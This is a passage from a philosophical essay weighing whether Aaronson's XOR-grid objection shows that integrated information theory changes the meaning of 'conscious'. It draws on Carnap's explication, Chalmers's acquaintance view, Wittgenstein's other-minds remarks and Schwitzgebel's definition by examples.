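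"Conscious" seems closer to "witch" than to "solid" here. Calling something conscious means that there is something it is like to be it, and we can't guarantee that this is true of one thing and false of another by using them as examples. Aaronson claims less than Flew, since he isn't trying to prove that anything exists. But he relies much more on negative examples, and it is easier to believe that every rock we pointed at had some hidden property than that every plank lacked the solidity we could feel.

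A closer parallel to his charge comes from a dispute over explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a precise one. Carnap said the new concept should be similar to the old one, more exact, fruitful (meaning that it lets us state many general laws) and as simple as possible. Like Aaronson, he used temperature as an example. Temperature appears in the laws of gases, and when one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature. But on a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench next to it, even though both are at the same temperature.

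Carnap's similarity requirement is quite loose. He wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* takes this to cover even changes to clear-cut cases. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) recounts Carnap's example of the everyday concept of a fish, which suits fishmongers perfectly well but which biologists replaced with one that excludes whales.

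P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that none of this helps anyone who is puzzled by the old concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that answering a question about an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, works through a case in which a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, so is the plate really neither warm nor cold? A thermometer can show that one of them has misjudged the plate's temperature, but it doesn't follow that one of them is wrong about whether the plate is warm. The thermometer also can't explain why neither seemed mistaken.

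Aaronson made the same charge as Strawson, that a theory had changed the subject, and used one of Carnap's examples, temperature. Aaronson thought the scientific concept of temperature didn't change the subject, because it agreed with common sense about ice and boiling water. Strawson would have accepted that it agreed, but still said it changed the subject for anyone puzzled about warmth. If Strawson was right, a theory can get the clear cases right and still change the subject. It is then less obvious that getting a few of them wrong is enough to change the subject.

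Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. He added that nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome (a machine for cutting very thin slices) of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. But as Patrick Maher pointed out, in an answer Pinder endorses, the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the very concept that Carnap would replace.

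Tononi is in the philosopher's position here, because he says that Φ measures experience, the ordinary thing that everyone has when they look at a wall, and doesn't offer it as a better tool for some specialised job. He therefore can't excuse a departure from common usage by saying that he needed a different concept. But he can say that he has kept the concept and found out something surprising about the thing it refers to. Pinder notes that Strawson's critique assumes that words don't refer to whatever underlying nature our use of them has been connected with all along. If they do, our puzzles may come from ignorance of the world rather than confusion in our concepts.

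If someone offered Φ as an explication, Carnap would ask which laws it lets us state. So far there are few, because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. He would also ask what the new concept is for. One commenter, Sid K, asked whether Tononi would rather watch the destruction of a grid of XOR gates or of a living human cerebellum. Sid K argued that nothing follows from calling the grid conscious if we owe it nothing, can't communicate with it and don't expect it to behave any differently. Will answered that a grid would experience space but no pain, and that we might not owe much to a person who could only ever experience staring at blank walls. That seems right, so the grid could be conscious even if we had no use for saying so.

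### How many clear cases can a theory miss?

David Lewis gave a well-known answer in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He started from platitudes about mental states that everyone knows, such as that injury causes pain and pain makes people wince, and proposed that words like "pain" name whatever states make most of these platitudes true. He compared this to a detective's story about three unknown conspirators, X, Y and Z. If the story fits Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then "X", "Y" and "Z" name them even if the detective has a few details wrong, but if it comes nowhere near fitting anyone, the letters name no one.

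If we just count the cases, integrated information theory does rather well by this standard. It implies that people are conscious when they are awake or dreaming but not in dreamless sleep, and that heaps of sand are not conscious. It gets the grid wrong, and perhaps the brain simulation, but a theory only has to get most cases right.

Lewis would probably have sided with Aaronson, but for a different reason. His platitudes were about what mental states do, and nothing in a grid does what pain does. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he did allow that a madman could be in pain even if his pain made him snap his fingers and think about mathematics, because he is in the same state that makes other people wince. It is hard to defend the grid in the same way, as a very odd case of what goes on in us, because Lewis preferred to judge a creature by others of its own kind, and there is no population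 of grids in which that state plays pain's usual role.

Frank Jackson addressed the worry about changing the subject in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He observed that anyone can prove that there are free actions by choosing a sufficiently undemanding meaning for "free", but people wanted to know whether there are free actions in the ordinary sense, or in some sense suitably close to it. To find the ordinary sense, Jackson asked which possible cases people would apply the word to, which is close to what Aaronson does. But "suitably close" is no more precise than "most", and Jackson had no formula for deciding when a theory has departed too far from the ordinary sense.

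Carnap's whales are a weak counterexample to the claim that a theory must get the clear cases right. Whales were always unusual for fish, since they breathe air and suckle their young, as Aristotle already knew. Biologists never proposed that clear cases such as trout weren't fish. They also learned about whales by studying them, but there is nothing more to learn by studying the grid. Everyone in the dispute knew from the start what its gates do and how they connect, and Tononi's theory is about which of these facts matter for consciousness.

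Planets are a better counterexample. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted seven: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Earth was what the planets went around, so it was a clear example of a non-planet. Followers of Copernicus took the Sun and the Moon off the list and added the Earth, which reversed three of the eight clearest judgments about what was a planet. Thomas Kuhn thought this changed the meaning of "planet", and Aaronson could agree. But it would be strange to say that Copernicus should have used another word, or that he wasn't talking about planets.

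So a theory can get paradigm cases badly wrong and still be a theory of consciousness. Whether it is seems to depend on what it explains and whether we can test it. Copernicus could explain why Mars sometimes appears to go backwards, and anyone could check his account against the sky. Aaronson's strongest point against Tononi may be that we have no comparable way to check integrated information theory, which is an objection about evidence more than about meaning. If we had independent tests for theories of consciousness and integrated information theory passed them all, the claim that the grid is conscious would seem much more like the claim that the Earth moves.

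### What could "more conscious" mean?

Griffith compared the idea that everything is slightly conscious to the Kelvin scale, on which even the coldest thing you have ever touched has a substantial amount of heat. Aaronson had no objection to that idea, only to how the theory ranked things by consciousness. He compared the ranking to a temperature scale that makes an ice cube hotter than the Sun. But it isn't obvious that anybody knows what "more conscious" means in the way that everybody knows what "hotter" means.

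Pautz (2015) therefore asked, in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, what a greater "amount" of consciousness would be. He was willing to accept strange predictions from an elegant theory that fitted the data, as long as he could tell what the predictions meant. In a longer treatment, *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, Pautz (2019) considered five things the "amount" might be and found problems with all of them.

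A rock concert is a more intense experience than a barely audible noise, and the sight of a Paris street is a more complex one than a smell of mint. Pautz thought that Tononi could mean neither intensity nor complexity by the degree of consciousness, since Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious. An experience can also be more determinate, as when you look straight at a tomato instead of seeing it from the corner of your eye, or more of it can be available for thought and action. But both of these have a maximum, reached when you see one exact shade or take in everything there is to take in, and Φ has none. A grid also doesn't think or act, so its experience can't be available for either.

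The remaining candidate is the number of different experiences a system can have. This number has no upper limit, and some of Tononi's earlier writing suggests this reading. But if you lost your sense of smell while looking at a white screen, you could then have far fewer experiences, so on this reading you would become less conscious even though your current experience hadn't changed. Tononi and Koch also count drowsy people as less conscious, though a drowsy person can presumably see all the colours and smell all the smells that other people can. Pautz concluded that until someone explains the term, Tononi and Koch might as well say that Φ measures the "bling-value" of a system's consciousness.

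He considered the possibility that we can't grasp what varies because we are stuck at a single level, like creatures who have only ever seen one shade of red and don't know other colours exist. But according to Tononi and Koch, our level rises as we mature and falls when we are drunk, so we should have some idea of what varies.

Defenders of the theory have a better reply, which is that the experience of a blank wall is not simple and that the "amount" is the amount of structure in an experience, as the 2022 version suggests. That at least gives the phrase a meaning, though probably not one anybody had in mind before hearing of the theory.

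Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen, in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), doubted that there is any single scale of consciousness. In their view, as described in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, overall states such as wakefulness and sedation differ at least in what can enter a person's experience and in how far the person can use it to act or report. A sedated patient may experience only fragments. Another patient might experience a great deal but be able to do almost nothing with it, and there may be no answer to which is more conscious. The idea of levels came from research on patients with brain injuries, but even there, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, the evidence suggests that no single brain mechanism underlies them. Hohwy's alternative, given in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*,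 is that "you're always either conscious or not conscious", and what varies is how much you are conscious of and what you do with it.

If Hohwy is right, Aaronson has to give something up as well. He ranked dogs and horses below people, and his axiom was that humans have consciousness "to a greater extent" than DVD players. He also accepted that a theory could make simple devices slightly conscious. On Hohwy's view, a simple device could be conscious of very little but not slightly conscious, so a photodiode with even the faintest experience would contradict common sense as much as the grid does. Aaronson could start objecting to photodiodes. Or he could say that he objects to how much the grid is supposed to experience, though nobody learned the word "conscious" from examples of how much something experiences.

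## Does the word get its meaning from one's own experience instead?

Chalmers doubted that "consciousness" gets its meaning from examples of other conscious things. In a comment under Aaronson's reply to Tononi, he contrasted "chair" with "divine". "Chair" gets its meaning from the sort of thing we count as a chair, so our judgments about clear cases can't be badly wrong. "Divine" may be different. Jesus is about as clear an example of divinity as there is, yet a Christian and an atheist who argue about whether he was divine probably mean the same thing by the word and disagree about Jesus. Chalmers called judgments like theirs bold hypotheses, which can be completely false.

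He thought it natural to group "consciousness" with "divine". Each of us understands the word "consciousness" through acquaintance with our own experience, which means by having experiences and noticing them. Each person has a single case to draw on, or a single series of cases over a lifetime. When we apply the word to other people, dogs and perhaps grids, we make further claims about the world, which don't fix what the word means. A theory could get many of these claims wrong and still be about consciousness.

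Chalmers's best argument for this concerns the solipsist, who believes that nobody else is conscious. If paradigm cases fix the meaning of "conscious", the solipsist is wrong about billions of them and must mean something else by the word. But then there would be nothing wrong with his opinion, just as he would be right that nobody else is "conscious" if he used the word to mean "identical to me". We think he is irrational and megalomaniacal because he means what we mean. Chalmers drew the same conclusion about the panpsychist, who believes that even elementary particles are conscious, and about Tononi and his grid.

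The comparison with "divine" is less helpful than the solipsist example. It shows that a word can have a famous example that doesn't fix its meaning, but "divine" presumably gets its meaning from a description, such as having the nature of a god, which people can learn without ever meeting a god. Nobody could explain "conscious" in the same way to something that had never had an experience, so Chalmers needs acquaintance to give the word its meaning.

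### The people who had only felt a kettle

Adam McKenty, another commenter, had already raised a similar doubt about Aaronson's comparison with heat. We can feel how hot or cold many different things are, such as ice cubes and bathwater, so we learn to separate heat from their other properties. McKenty imagined people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that the kettle gets hot only when someone plugs it in and switches it on, and that it then steams and makes a certain noise. They would probably feel sure that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug or switch, but think that a dishwasher could be, because it has both and also gives off steam.

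These people would make excellent predictions about kettles and decent ones about slow cookers. They might eventually drop their bias towards things with plugs and propose a fundamental theory of heat, on which anything that produces steam is hot, but they would still be completely wrong about what heat is.

In McKenty's view we are in the same position with consciousness, which each of us can observe directly in only one system. Intelligent behaviour may correspond to the plug and switch, though McKenty didn't say that it does. He allowed that perhaps only kettle-like things are conscious, and argued only that we can't trust our intuitions to tell us which things are.

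The analogy assumes that the kettle people's word "heat" already means heat, and not steaming or being plugged in. That seems right, because they feel the heat and name what they feel. But Chalmers believes the same about "consciousness", so the analogy illustrates his view without proving it. It also makes our position look better than it is, because the kettle people might one day find a way to touch a frying pan, while we have no idea what the equivalent would be for a grid.

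A commenter signing as Jochen argued that you can infer someone else's consciousness from your own only if you assume that some property of yours is enough for consciousness and that they have it too. Any list of conscious and unconscious things depends on an assumption like this, and Φ is one candidate for the property. Jochen concluded that when Aaronson complains that integrated information theory produces the wrong list, he is only saying that he prefers a different candidate.

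Aaronson replied that our access to heat isn't so direct either. Someone could insist that boiling water is intrinsically cold and that touching it makes it seem hot. A non-expert might not know how to refute this, but could fairly say that anyone who believes it has taken on a "staggering burden of evidence". Aaronson thought the same of anyone who says that grids have experiences and simulated people don't. He may well be right, but asking for evidence makes sense only if we understand the claim. If Tononi meant something else by "conscious", he would need to give us a definition, and evidence wouldn't help.

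### True and apparent consciousness

Aaronson first responded to the kettle example by agreeing with McKenty and changing the comparison. He wrote that heat in his argument had always stood for the observable correlates of consciousness, such as intelligence, and not for consciousness itself. McKenty found this puzzling, because if we can observe the correlates, we don't need intuition to tell us which things have them.

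Aaronson then introduced the term "apparent consciousness" for the kind of intelligent behaviour "that ought to lead reasonable people to infer the presence of consciousness". He thought each of us can know of consciousness only in our own case, because any other system could be a zombie, the philosophers' name for something that behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing. Apparent consciousness can at least be observed, although nobody can yet define it, and the best we can do is list clear cases, such as humans, who have it, and rocks, which don't. He now understood solving the Pretty-Hard Problem as finding a mathematical criterion for apparent consciousness.

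In a later comment, addressed to Chalmers, he accepted that there might also be a fact about which systems are "truly conscious". Perhaps God gives souls to some physical systems and not others. Then it would make sense to ask whether a tree has a soul, and people who disagreed could not settle the question by agreeing to use different words. But he thought true consciousness is inaccessible almost by definition, so anyone who wants a connection with neuroscience or everyday life has to switch to apparent consciousness.

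This is a significant concession, because he himself proposed ending the dispute with Tononi by agreeing to use different words. That could work only if the two of them were not disagreeing about true consciousness.

Chalmers replied that they were. He was certain that Tononi intended a theory of true consciousness. If Aaronson's complaint was that nobody can verify any such theory, it applied to all of them equally, and the expander graph was irrelevant. If the expander was supposed to count against a theory of true consciousness, Aaronson still had to explain why, and clear cases of apparent consciousness wouldn't help much. Chalmers also thought that finding out which systems seem conscious was a "pretty easy" problem. Psychologists could ask people, as several already had, and a traditional philosopher could do it from an armchair.

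Aaronson answered that even apparent consciousness is a hard problem, because people's intuitions are clear about rocks but not about fish, fetuses, coma patients or AIs. He argued that a poll couldn't settle those cases any more than it could settle whether x sin(1/x) is continuous. Chalmers accepted that some cases are unclear, but replied that a mathematician could still, in principle, find a simple theory that fits our intuitions by reasoning alone.

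In the rest of his answer, Aaronson argued that introspection could contribute very little. If he talks to a rock and it just sits there, everyone present can see this, and can see that the others see it too. He then imagined that 99% of people, after staring at a blank wall for long enough, "just see" that a grid is conscious. Nobody could be sure that anyone else had reached that state, and if Aaronson failed to reach it, he would have almost no way to find out what he had done wrong.

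Chalmers pointed out that scientists rarely look at the same oscilloscope together. They mostly believe one another's reports and repeat the experiments, and people can do both with experience, for example by trying a visual illusion on themselves. Aaronson granted that checking an instrument reading and checking an experience differ only in degree, but thought the difference was extremely large. Someone who can't find the waveform on a screen can point and ask "that one?", but someone who can't reproduce another person's rumination on the nature of Being has nothing to point to. Chalmers suggested starting with plain reports, such as whether you are experiencing an X in the centre of your visual field, and leaving the obscure ones for later.

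Aaronson may be right that introspection is a poor instrument, but Chalmers had asked what Tononi's theory is about, not how to check it. The silent rock doesn't settle Chalmers's question either. Everyone can see that the rock lacks apparent consciousness, but by Aaronson's own account, nobody can observe whether it has the other kind.

### What is left of the renaming argument

Aaronson argued that a definition that gets the paradigm cases wrong must define something else. If the paradigm cases are cases of apparent consciousness, he is right about the grid. Tononi calls the grid conscious even though it does nothing intelligent, so he can't be talking about apparent consciousness. But Tononi never claimed to be, and he thinks a computer simulating Aaronson would have all of Aaronson's apparent consciousness and no experience.

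If they are cases of true consciousness, the argument works only if our judgments about rocks and walls are part of what the word means. Chalmers's solipsist makes it hard to believe that our judgments about other people are part of the meaning of "conscious", and it would be strange if our judgments about walls did more to fix that meaning.

Apparent consciousness can't replace consciousness either, because it is defined in terms of consciousness. You have to understand "consciousness" before you can ask which behaviour ought to lead people to infer it. McKenty saw this and wrote that Aaronson's intuitions about apparent consciousness were really intuitions about where true consciousness ought to be, which brings us back to the kettle example. The "ought" in the definition adds another problem. If Tononi is right that ordinary computers experience nothing, reasonable people who knew this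 ought not to infer consciousness from anything a computer says, however clever. So we would need the correct theory of true consciousness before we could say which systems are apparently conscious. Aaronson could avoid this by leaving out "ought" and talking only about intelligent behaviour, but we already call that "intelligence".

On Chalmers's view, Aaronson needs a new term, and he supplied a good one, though "paradigm-case consciousness" would also work. Tononi doesn't need the term "IIT consciousness", because he means what everyone means by "consciousness", though he may be very wrong about which things have it.

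If your own experience fixes the meaning of the word, a theory can still miss its subject by being wrong about your experience. A theory that implied you feel nothing during a toothache, because your brain lacks the right kind of structure, would describe that structure rather than consciousness. Tononi begins with his own experience partly to avoid this problem, but nobody has calculated Φ for a human brain, so nobody knows whether he has succeeded.

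### How can anyone think about an experience?

Chalmers didn't say much in the comments about how acquaintance gives a word its meaning. Philosophers have worked on this question by studying phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about experiences in terms of what they are like to have. The standard example is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned everything physical about colour vision without ever leaving a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a red rose, she seems to acquire a way of thinking about the experience of red that she couldn't have got from a textbook.

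Papineau writes in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that nearly all philosophers who work on consciousness, including most materialists, accept that there are such concepts. These materialists hold that Mary has found a new way to think about a physical property she already knew about. We can therefore accept Chalmers's view of what the word means without accepting his view that experience is something over and above the physical.

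Philosophers agree much less about how phenomenal concepts work. Brian Loar compared them to the concepts we use to recognise things. As Livingston explains in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, we can recognise further instances of a type without knowing in detail what sets it apart, so you can recognise an itch without knowing anything about nerves. Loar held that the phenomenal concept and the physical concept both refer directly to the same property. Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, objects that Loar never explains why two such different concepts should refer to the same thing.

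In his 2002 book *Thinking about Consciousness*, Papineau proposed that a phenomenal concept works like a pair of quotation marks. You think "the experience: ___" and fill the blank with an experience you are having or imagining. But Mary can later think, truly, that she is neither having nor imagining that experience, which would be impossible if thinking about it required one or the other. In his revised account, the concept is more like a stored impression of a bird you once saw in your garden, which you can use to think about the bird after it has gone. Katalin Balog also favours a quotation model, while Chalmers takes phenomenal concepts to be unlike any other kind of concept.

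A person could have a concept of any of these kinds without ever having sorted rocks from people, which is what Chalmers needs. But his claim is about a word, and in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* he holds that the public phrase "red experience" gets its reference through red things in the outside world. "Consciousness" is a public word too, and nobody learned it by introspection alone. Public examples therefore play a role, as Aaronson might hope, but a minor one. A ripe tomato helps people find a red experience but isn't one itself. Similarly, when a parent asks a child who has fallen over whether it hurts, the fall helps the child find the pain, and neither example requires teaching anyone that walls aren't conscious.

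Aaronson would get more support from functionalism, which Papineau describes as the older materialist view. It holds that all our concepts of conscious states pick them out by their causal roles, meaning what produces them and what they lead to. Chalmers said that the philosopher Daniel Dennett would take "consciousness" to mean a certain sort of functioning or behaviour, and would say we learn the word by seeing various systems function. Koch mentioned in the same thread that Dennett compares consciousness to fame. A person can't be famous in secret, with no effect on anybody, and perhaps a grid can't be conscious in secret either. The meaning of the word would then rule out a conscious grid, as Aaronson believed.

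But Aaronson would have to give up a good deal to accept functionalism. If "consciousness" is just a word for some kind of functioning, then explaining the functioning explains consciousness, and there is no hard problem. Aaronson thinks there is one. He also relies on zombies to show that we can't observe consciousness in others, and functionalists of this kind have to say that zombies are inconceivable. They also have to say that Mary gains no new concept when she sees the rose. Papineau reports wide agreement that they are wrong about both zombies and Mary.

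Chalmers had remarked that people who think of consciousness in this way usually deny the hard problem. Aaronson answered that he didn't mind if he was pioneering a new but consistent combination of views. His views are consistent only because he uses behaviour to define apparent consciousness, not true consciousness. For the same reason, they don't show that Tononi has misused the word.

### Five o'clock on the sun

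A more serious objection to Chalmers would remain even if everything he said about your own case were true. The objection is that knowing what experience is from having it doesn't tell you what it would be for something else to have it. Saying that the other thing has the same as you have doesn't explain this. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein compared that answer to explaining "it's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it's the same time there as it is here when it's 5 o'clock. The time of day on Earth depends on where the sun is in the sky. We have no idea what would count as the same time of day on the sun itself, so being told that it's the same doesn't help.

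Wittgenstein's other example was a stove. He accepted, as a point of grammar, that if you and the stove are both in pain, then the stove has what you have. But this doesn't explain what we are supposing when we suppose that a stove is in pain. The words "the stove is in pain" may bring all sorts of pictures to mind, but he thought they had no further use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* calls this the conceptual problem of other minds. The problem is how you could even have the thought that other people have experiences, so it comes before the more familiar problem of how you can know that they do. Chalmers's solipsist has the thought and rejects it. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, a true solipsist understands "pain" to mean "my pain" and can attach no meaning to the idea of anyone else's. If we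 all get the word only from our own case, it isn't obvious why we don't all understand it that way.

Wittgenstein also imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, and some might be empty, without affecting how people used the word. Wittgenstein concluded that if "beetle" has a use in their language, it isn't as the name of the thing in the box. Chalmers needs Tononi and the rest of us to mean the same thing by "consciousness". If we each use the word to name what is in our own box, we mean the same thing only if the boxes contain the same sort of thing. It is reasonable to believe this about human beings, who have similar brains and report similar experiences, but it would be harder to defend if we had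 only our own case to go on.

Wittgenstein's own view was that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees or is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. A pot in a fairy tale can see and hear, but it behaves like a human being in that it also talks. Children say that their dolls are in pain, but this use of the word depends on the ordinary one. If we try to imagine a stone having sensations, we don't know where to begin, but with a wriggling fly the difficulty vanishes and pain "seems able to get a foothold".

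By Wittgenstein's rule, we can't call a grid of XOR gates conscious, because it behaves nothing like a person. That seems to support Aaronson, but the rule also covers the word "unconscious". A patient under anaesthetic is unconscious, while a stone is neither conscious nor unconscious. If that is right, rocks and walls are not clear cases of things that lack consciousness, because the question doesn't arise for them. It is then as pointless to deny that the grid is conscious as to assert it. Wittgenstein's rule also seems to let us call a machine conscious if it behaves enough like a person, which fits Aaronson's view better than Tononi's.

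### Is consciousness more like a time of day or like heat?

One could reply that Wittgenstein has described how we learn to use these words and judge particular cases, but that the facts might go beyond both. He would not have accepted this distinction between the facts and our ways of learning and judging. A few remarks later in *Philosophical Investigations*, he treats asking how we could verify a sentence as one way of asking what someone means by it. But people understood the claim that the far side of the Moon had mountains long before anyone could check it.

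A better reply is that the argument depends on which example we choose. "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" makes no sense, but "it's as hot as a kettle on the sun" does, though it is false. The surface of the sun is about fifteen times as hot as boiling water on the Kelvin scale, and we learned this without going there. McKenty's kettle people could have meaningfully asked whether the sun was hot, even with no idea how to find out, as long as their word picked out a property that things have or lack whether or not anyone can detect it.

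Christopher Peacocke takes this side in *Conceiving of Conscious States*. He thinks we understand other people's conscious states by grasping an identity, so that someone else is in pain if they are in the same state you are in when you are in pain. He describes this as a middle way between the later Wittgenstein and Gottlob Frege, and adds that any such account has to fit with a believable explanation of how we know of conscious states in ourselves and others. We have the beginnings of such an explanation for other people but not for grids, which is a reason to doubt Tononi's claim but not to call it meaningless.

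But it might be hard to say which states count as the same, as Papineau's example of a bird shows. When you look at a bird in your garden and form a concept of it, you might be thinking of that particular bird or of its species, and its appearance doesn't determine which. Papineau says it depends on which features you would expect to find again. You are thinking of the individual if you would expect the next one to have the same missing claw, and of the species if you would only expect it to eat seeds.

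Every experience you have ever had was in a human being. If the main theories of consciousness are even roughly right about people, then integrated information, a global workspace and some representation of your own mental states were all present during most of those experiences. Because they occur together in you, nothing you could notice in your own experience seems to settle which of them you named when you called it "consciousness". If you named integrated information, the grid may be conscious, but if you named either of the others, it isn't.

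The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks there may be nothing to decide in cases like this. In The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he agrees with Chalmers that each of us defines consciousness from our own case, but adds that we aren't entitled to intuitions about what else has it until we know what our concept picks out. In his view, it picks out perceptual information that the brain broadcasts through a global workspace. He holds that consciousness is all or nothing, because there is definitely something it is like to see even a vague shape in the mist. But animals' minds resemble ours to different degrees and in different respects, and nothing in the way we apply the concept to ourselves fixes how close the resemblance must be for an animal to count as conscious. Any line we drew would be a stipulation. Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about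 whether a monkey or a honey bee is conscious. He doesn't think this matters, since someone who knew everything about how the bee's mind works would have nothing left to find out.

Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, similarly argues that our concepts of conscious states are too vague for science to match them with any specific material property. According to Times Higher Education's *No way into Moggy's mind*, his favourite comparison is the question of whether he himself is bald. On his view, even an omniscient God couldn't tell us whether a silicon copy of a person is conscious, because our concept isn't precise enough for there to be an answer. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) finds several problems with his argument and concludes that it fails.

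Eric Thomson, commenting under Carruthers's post, objected that the argument doesn't show there is no fact about whether cats are conscious. He argued that if cats are conscious but our concepts don't let us know what their experiences are like, then our knowledge is limited. Carruthers replied that his silence about cats is a fault in the theory only if subjective experience is something beyond everything an outside observer could describe.

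Chalmers believes that consciousness is something further, beyond the physical. If he is right, you name that further thing when you attend to your own experience, and the grid either has it or doesn't, even if no one can ever find out. For a materialist there is no further thing, so the word has to pick out one physical property from several that always occur together in people, and one person's life may be too small a sample to single it out. Tononi would answer that only one of these properties, a system's integrated cause-effect structure, is what experience is. But that answer depends on his theory being true. Someone who doubts the theory can mean the same thing by "consciousness" as he does, and that shared meaning doesn't settle whether the grid is conscious.

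## Can consciousness be defined by pointing at clear examples?

Chalmers gives each of us one clear example of consciousness, our own, but a single example fits too many descriptions. The natural remedy is to add more examples, including examples of what consciousness isn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried this in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016). He considered a definition innocent if people could accept it without having to believe something doubtful, such as that experience isn't physical or that we can't be wrong about it.

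He thought the usual kinds of definition wouldn't work. We can define a rectangle by its components, as a flat four-sided figure with right angles, and a heart by its function of pumping blood. But researchers don't agree on what consciousness does, and the concept doesn't seem to have components. Synonyms such as "what it's like" raise the same worries as the word itself. So he defined consciousness with examples, the way you might explain "furniture" by saying that tables, chairs and lamps are furniture and that doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners aren't. Most people would then count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen, even if they couldn't define the word.

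### The most obvious difference

You can try many of Schwitzgebel's positive examples yourself. You can press the heels of your hands against your closed eyes until you see coloured shapes, or imagine the tune of "Happy Birthday". You can also remember a moment of fear on the road, or thinking "what a jerk!" about someone rude. He also includes dreams, and the same sorts of experience in other people. A solipsist would reject the examples from other people, but could still find the common feature in the rest.

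Some of the negative examples are bodily processes, such as fingernail growth and fat absorption in your intestines. Others are mental, such as your knowledge that six times four is twenty-four, which you probably weren't experiencing until you read this sentence. If a picture appears on a screen for a few thousandths of a second and another image immediately covers it, you don't see the picture, even if it influences what you do later. You also have no visual experience of what is behind your head.

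On this definition, phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. "Obvious" here means obvious to someone without special training, and Schwitzgebel asks readers not to look for clever alternatives. "Being conscious and within 30 miles of the Earth's surface" also fits the examples, and "being available to the brain's central workspace" may fit them too, but neither is the feature that "kind of smacks you in the face".

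He adds that the definition must leave us free to wonder about doubtful cases, such as whether a snail feels anything when you touch its eyestalk. If "conscious" simply meant "sensitive to stimuli", the snail would be conscious by definition, and if it meant "able to report one's mental states", the snail wouldn't be. The wonder doesn't have to last, just as you can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until you work out that it never does.

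A definition by example can go wrong if the learner picks up the wrong feature. Suppose you teach a child the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right. She could conclude that the word means "rectangle on the left", though children don't usually think like that. A harder problem is that two fairly obvious features may both fit the examples. Some researchers think you feel your feet in your shoes all day, and others think you feel them only when you pay attention. Schwitzgebel left this case off his lists of positive and negative examples, so if the first group is right, his examples fit both experience in general and experience that you are attending to. He says he means whichever concept leaves the question open. The examples might also have nothing important in common, or the feature people think they see in them might not exist.

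The examples may also be a biased sample. Schwitzgebel (2026) raises this problem against higher-order theories in *AI and Consciousness*. You can only list experiences that you have noticed or can remember. If noticing an experience requires your mind to represent it, all your examples will involve such a representation, whether or not experience in general does. Tononi's axioms seem open to the same objection. He says that every experience is unified, but the evidence comes from experiences that somebody noticed and described. Schwitzgebel lists unity among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and argues that we can't learn by introspection which of them are. He had already warned in a blog post (Schwitzgebel, 2020) against building claims of this kind into the definition.

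### Fingernails and walls

Aaronson's negative examples are mostly whole objects, such as rocks, walls, livers and DVD players, while Schwitzgebel's are mostly states and processes within a person. The difference matters even for examples as similar as livers and the absorption of fat. Aaronson claims that a liver has no experience, while Schwitzgebel claims that *you* don't experience your fat being absorbed, which would still be true if your intestines had some dim experience of their own.

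Tononi can accept nearly everything on Schwitzgebel's list. According to integrated information theory, your experience excludes anything outside the main conscious system in your brain, presumably including your intestines and fingernails. Supporters of the other theories can accept the list too. A global workspace theorist would say that the briefly flashed picture never reaches the workspace, and a higher-order theorist would say that you never represent yourself as seeing it. The list leaves open whether the grid is conscious, as it does for the snail.

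Aaronson's list includes the circuits that run an error-correcting code as a clear example of something unconscious. If this is right, no feature of those circuits can be enough for consciousness. They can have a great deal of integrated information, at least once we feed their outputs back in as inputs, so Tononi's theory would be wrong, whatever we learned from studying brains. The two lists have much the same positive examples, and the disagreement about the grid comes almost entirely from the negative ones.

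In his 2026 book, Schwitzgebel treats results like the grid as serious challenges to integrated information theory, but not as decisive refutations. He is also less sure than Aaronson that a group of people has no consciousness of its own. In 2016 he wondered whether the United States might be conscious, though he doubted many people would join him.

It's fair to object that he chose a convenient list, since people asked for something unconscious would probably name a rock long before the absorption of fat. But rocks don't much help someone learn the word. Suppose a learner hears that people and dogs are conscious and that rocks, walls and livers aren't. The most obvious difference is that people and dogs perceive things and act intelligently, so the learner could easily conclude that "conscious" means "intelligent", just as someone who learned "pink" with only green and black things for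 contrast might think it meant "reddish". Including your unused knowledge of multiplication among the unconscious examples prevents this mistake, because that knowledge is mental and helps you act intelligently but isn't an experience.

Aaronson's examples fit intelligence at least as well as they fit experience. This makes it less surprising that he later said he was looking for a criterion of "apparent consciousness", meaning the intelligent behaviour from which we infer actual consciousness.

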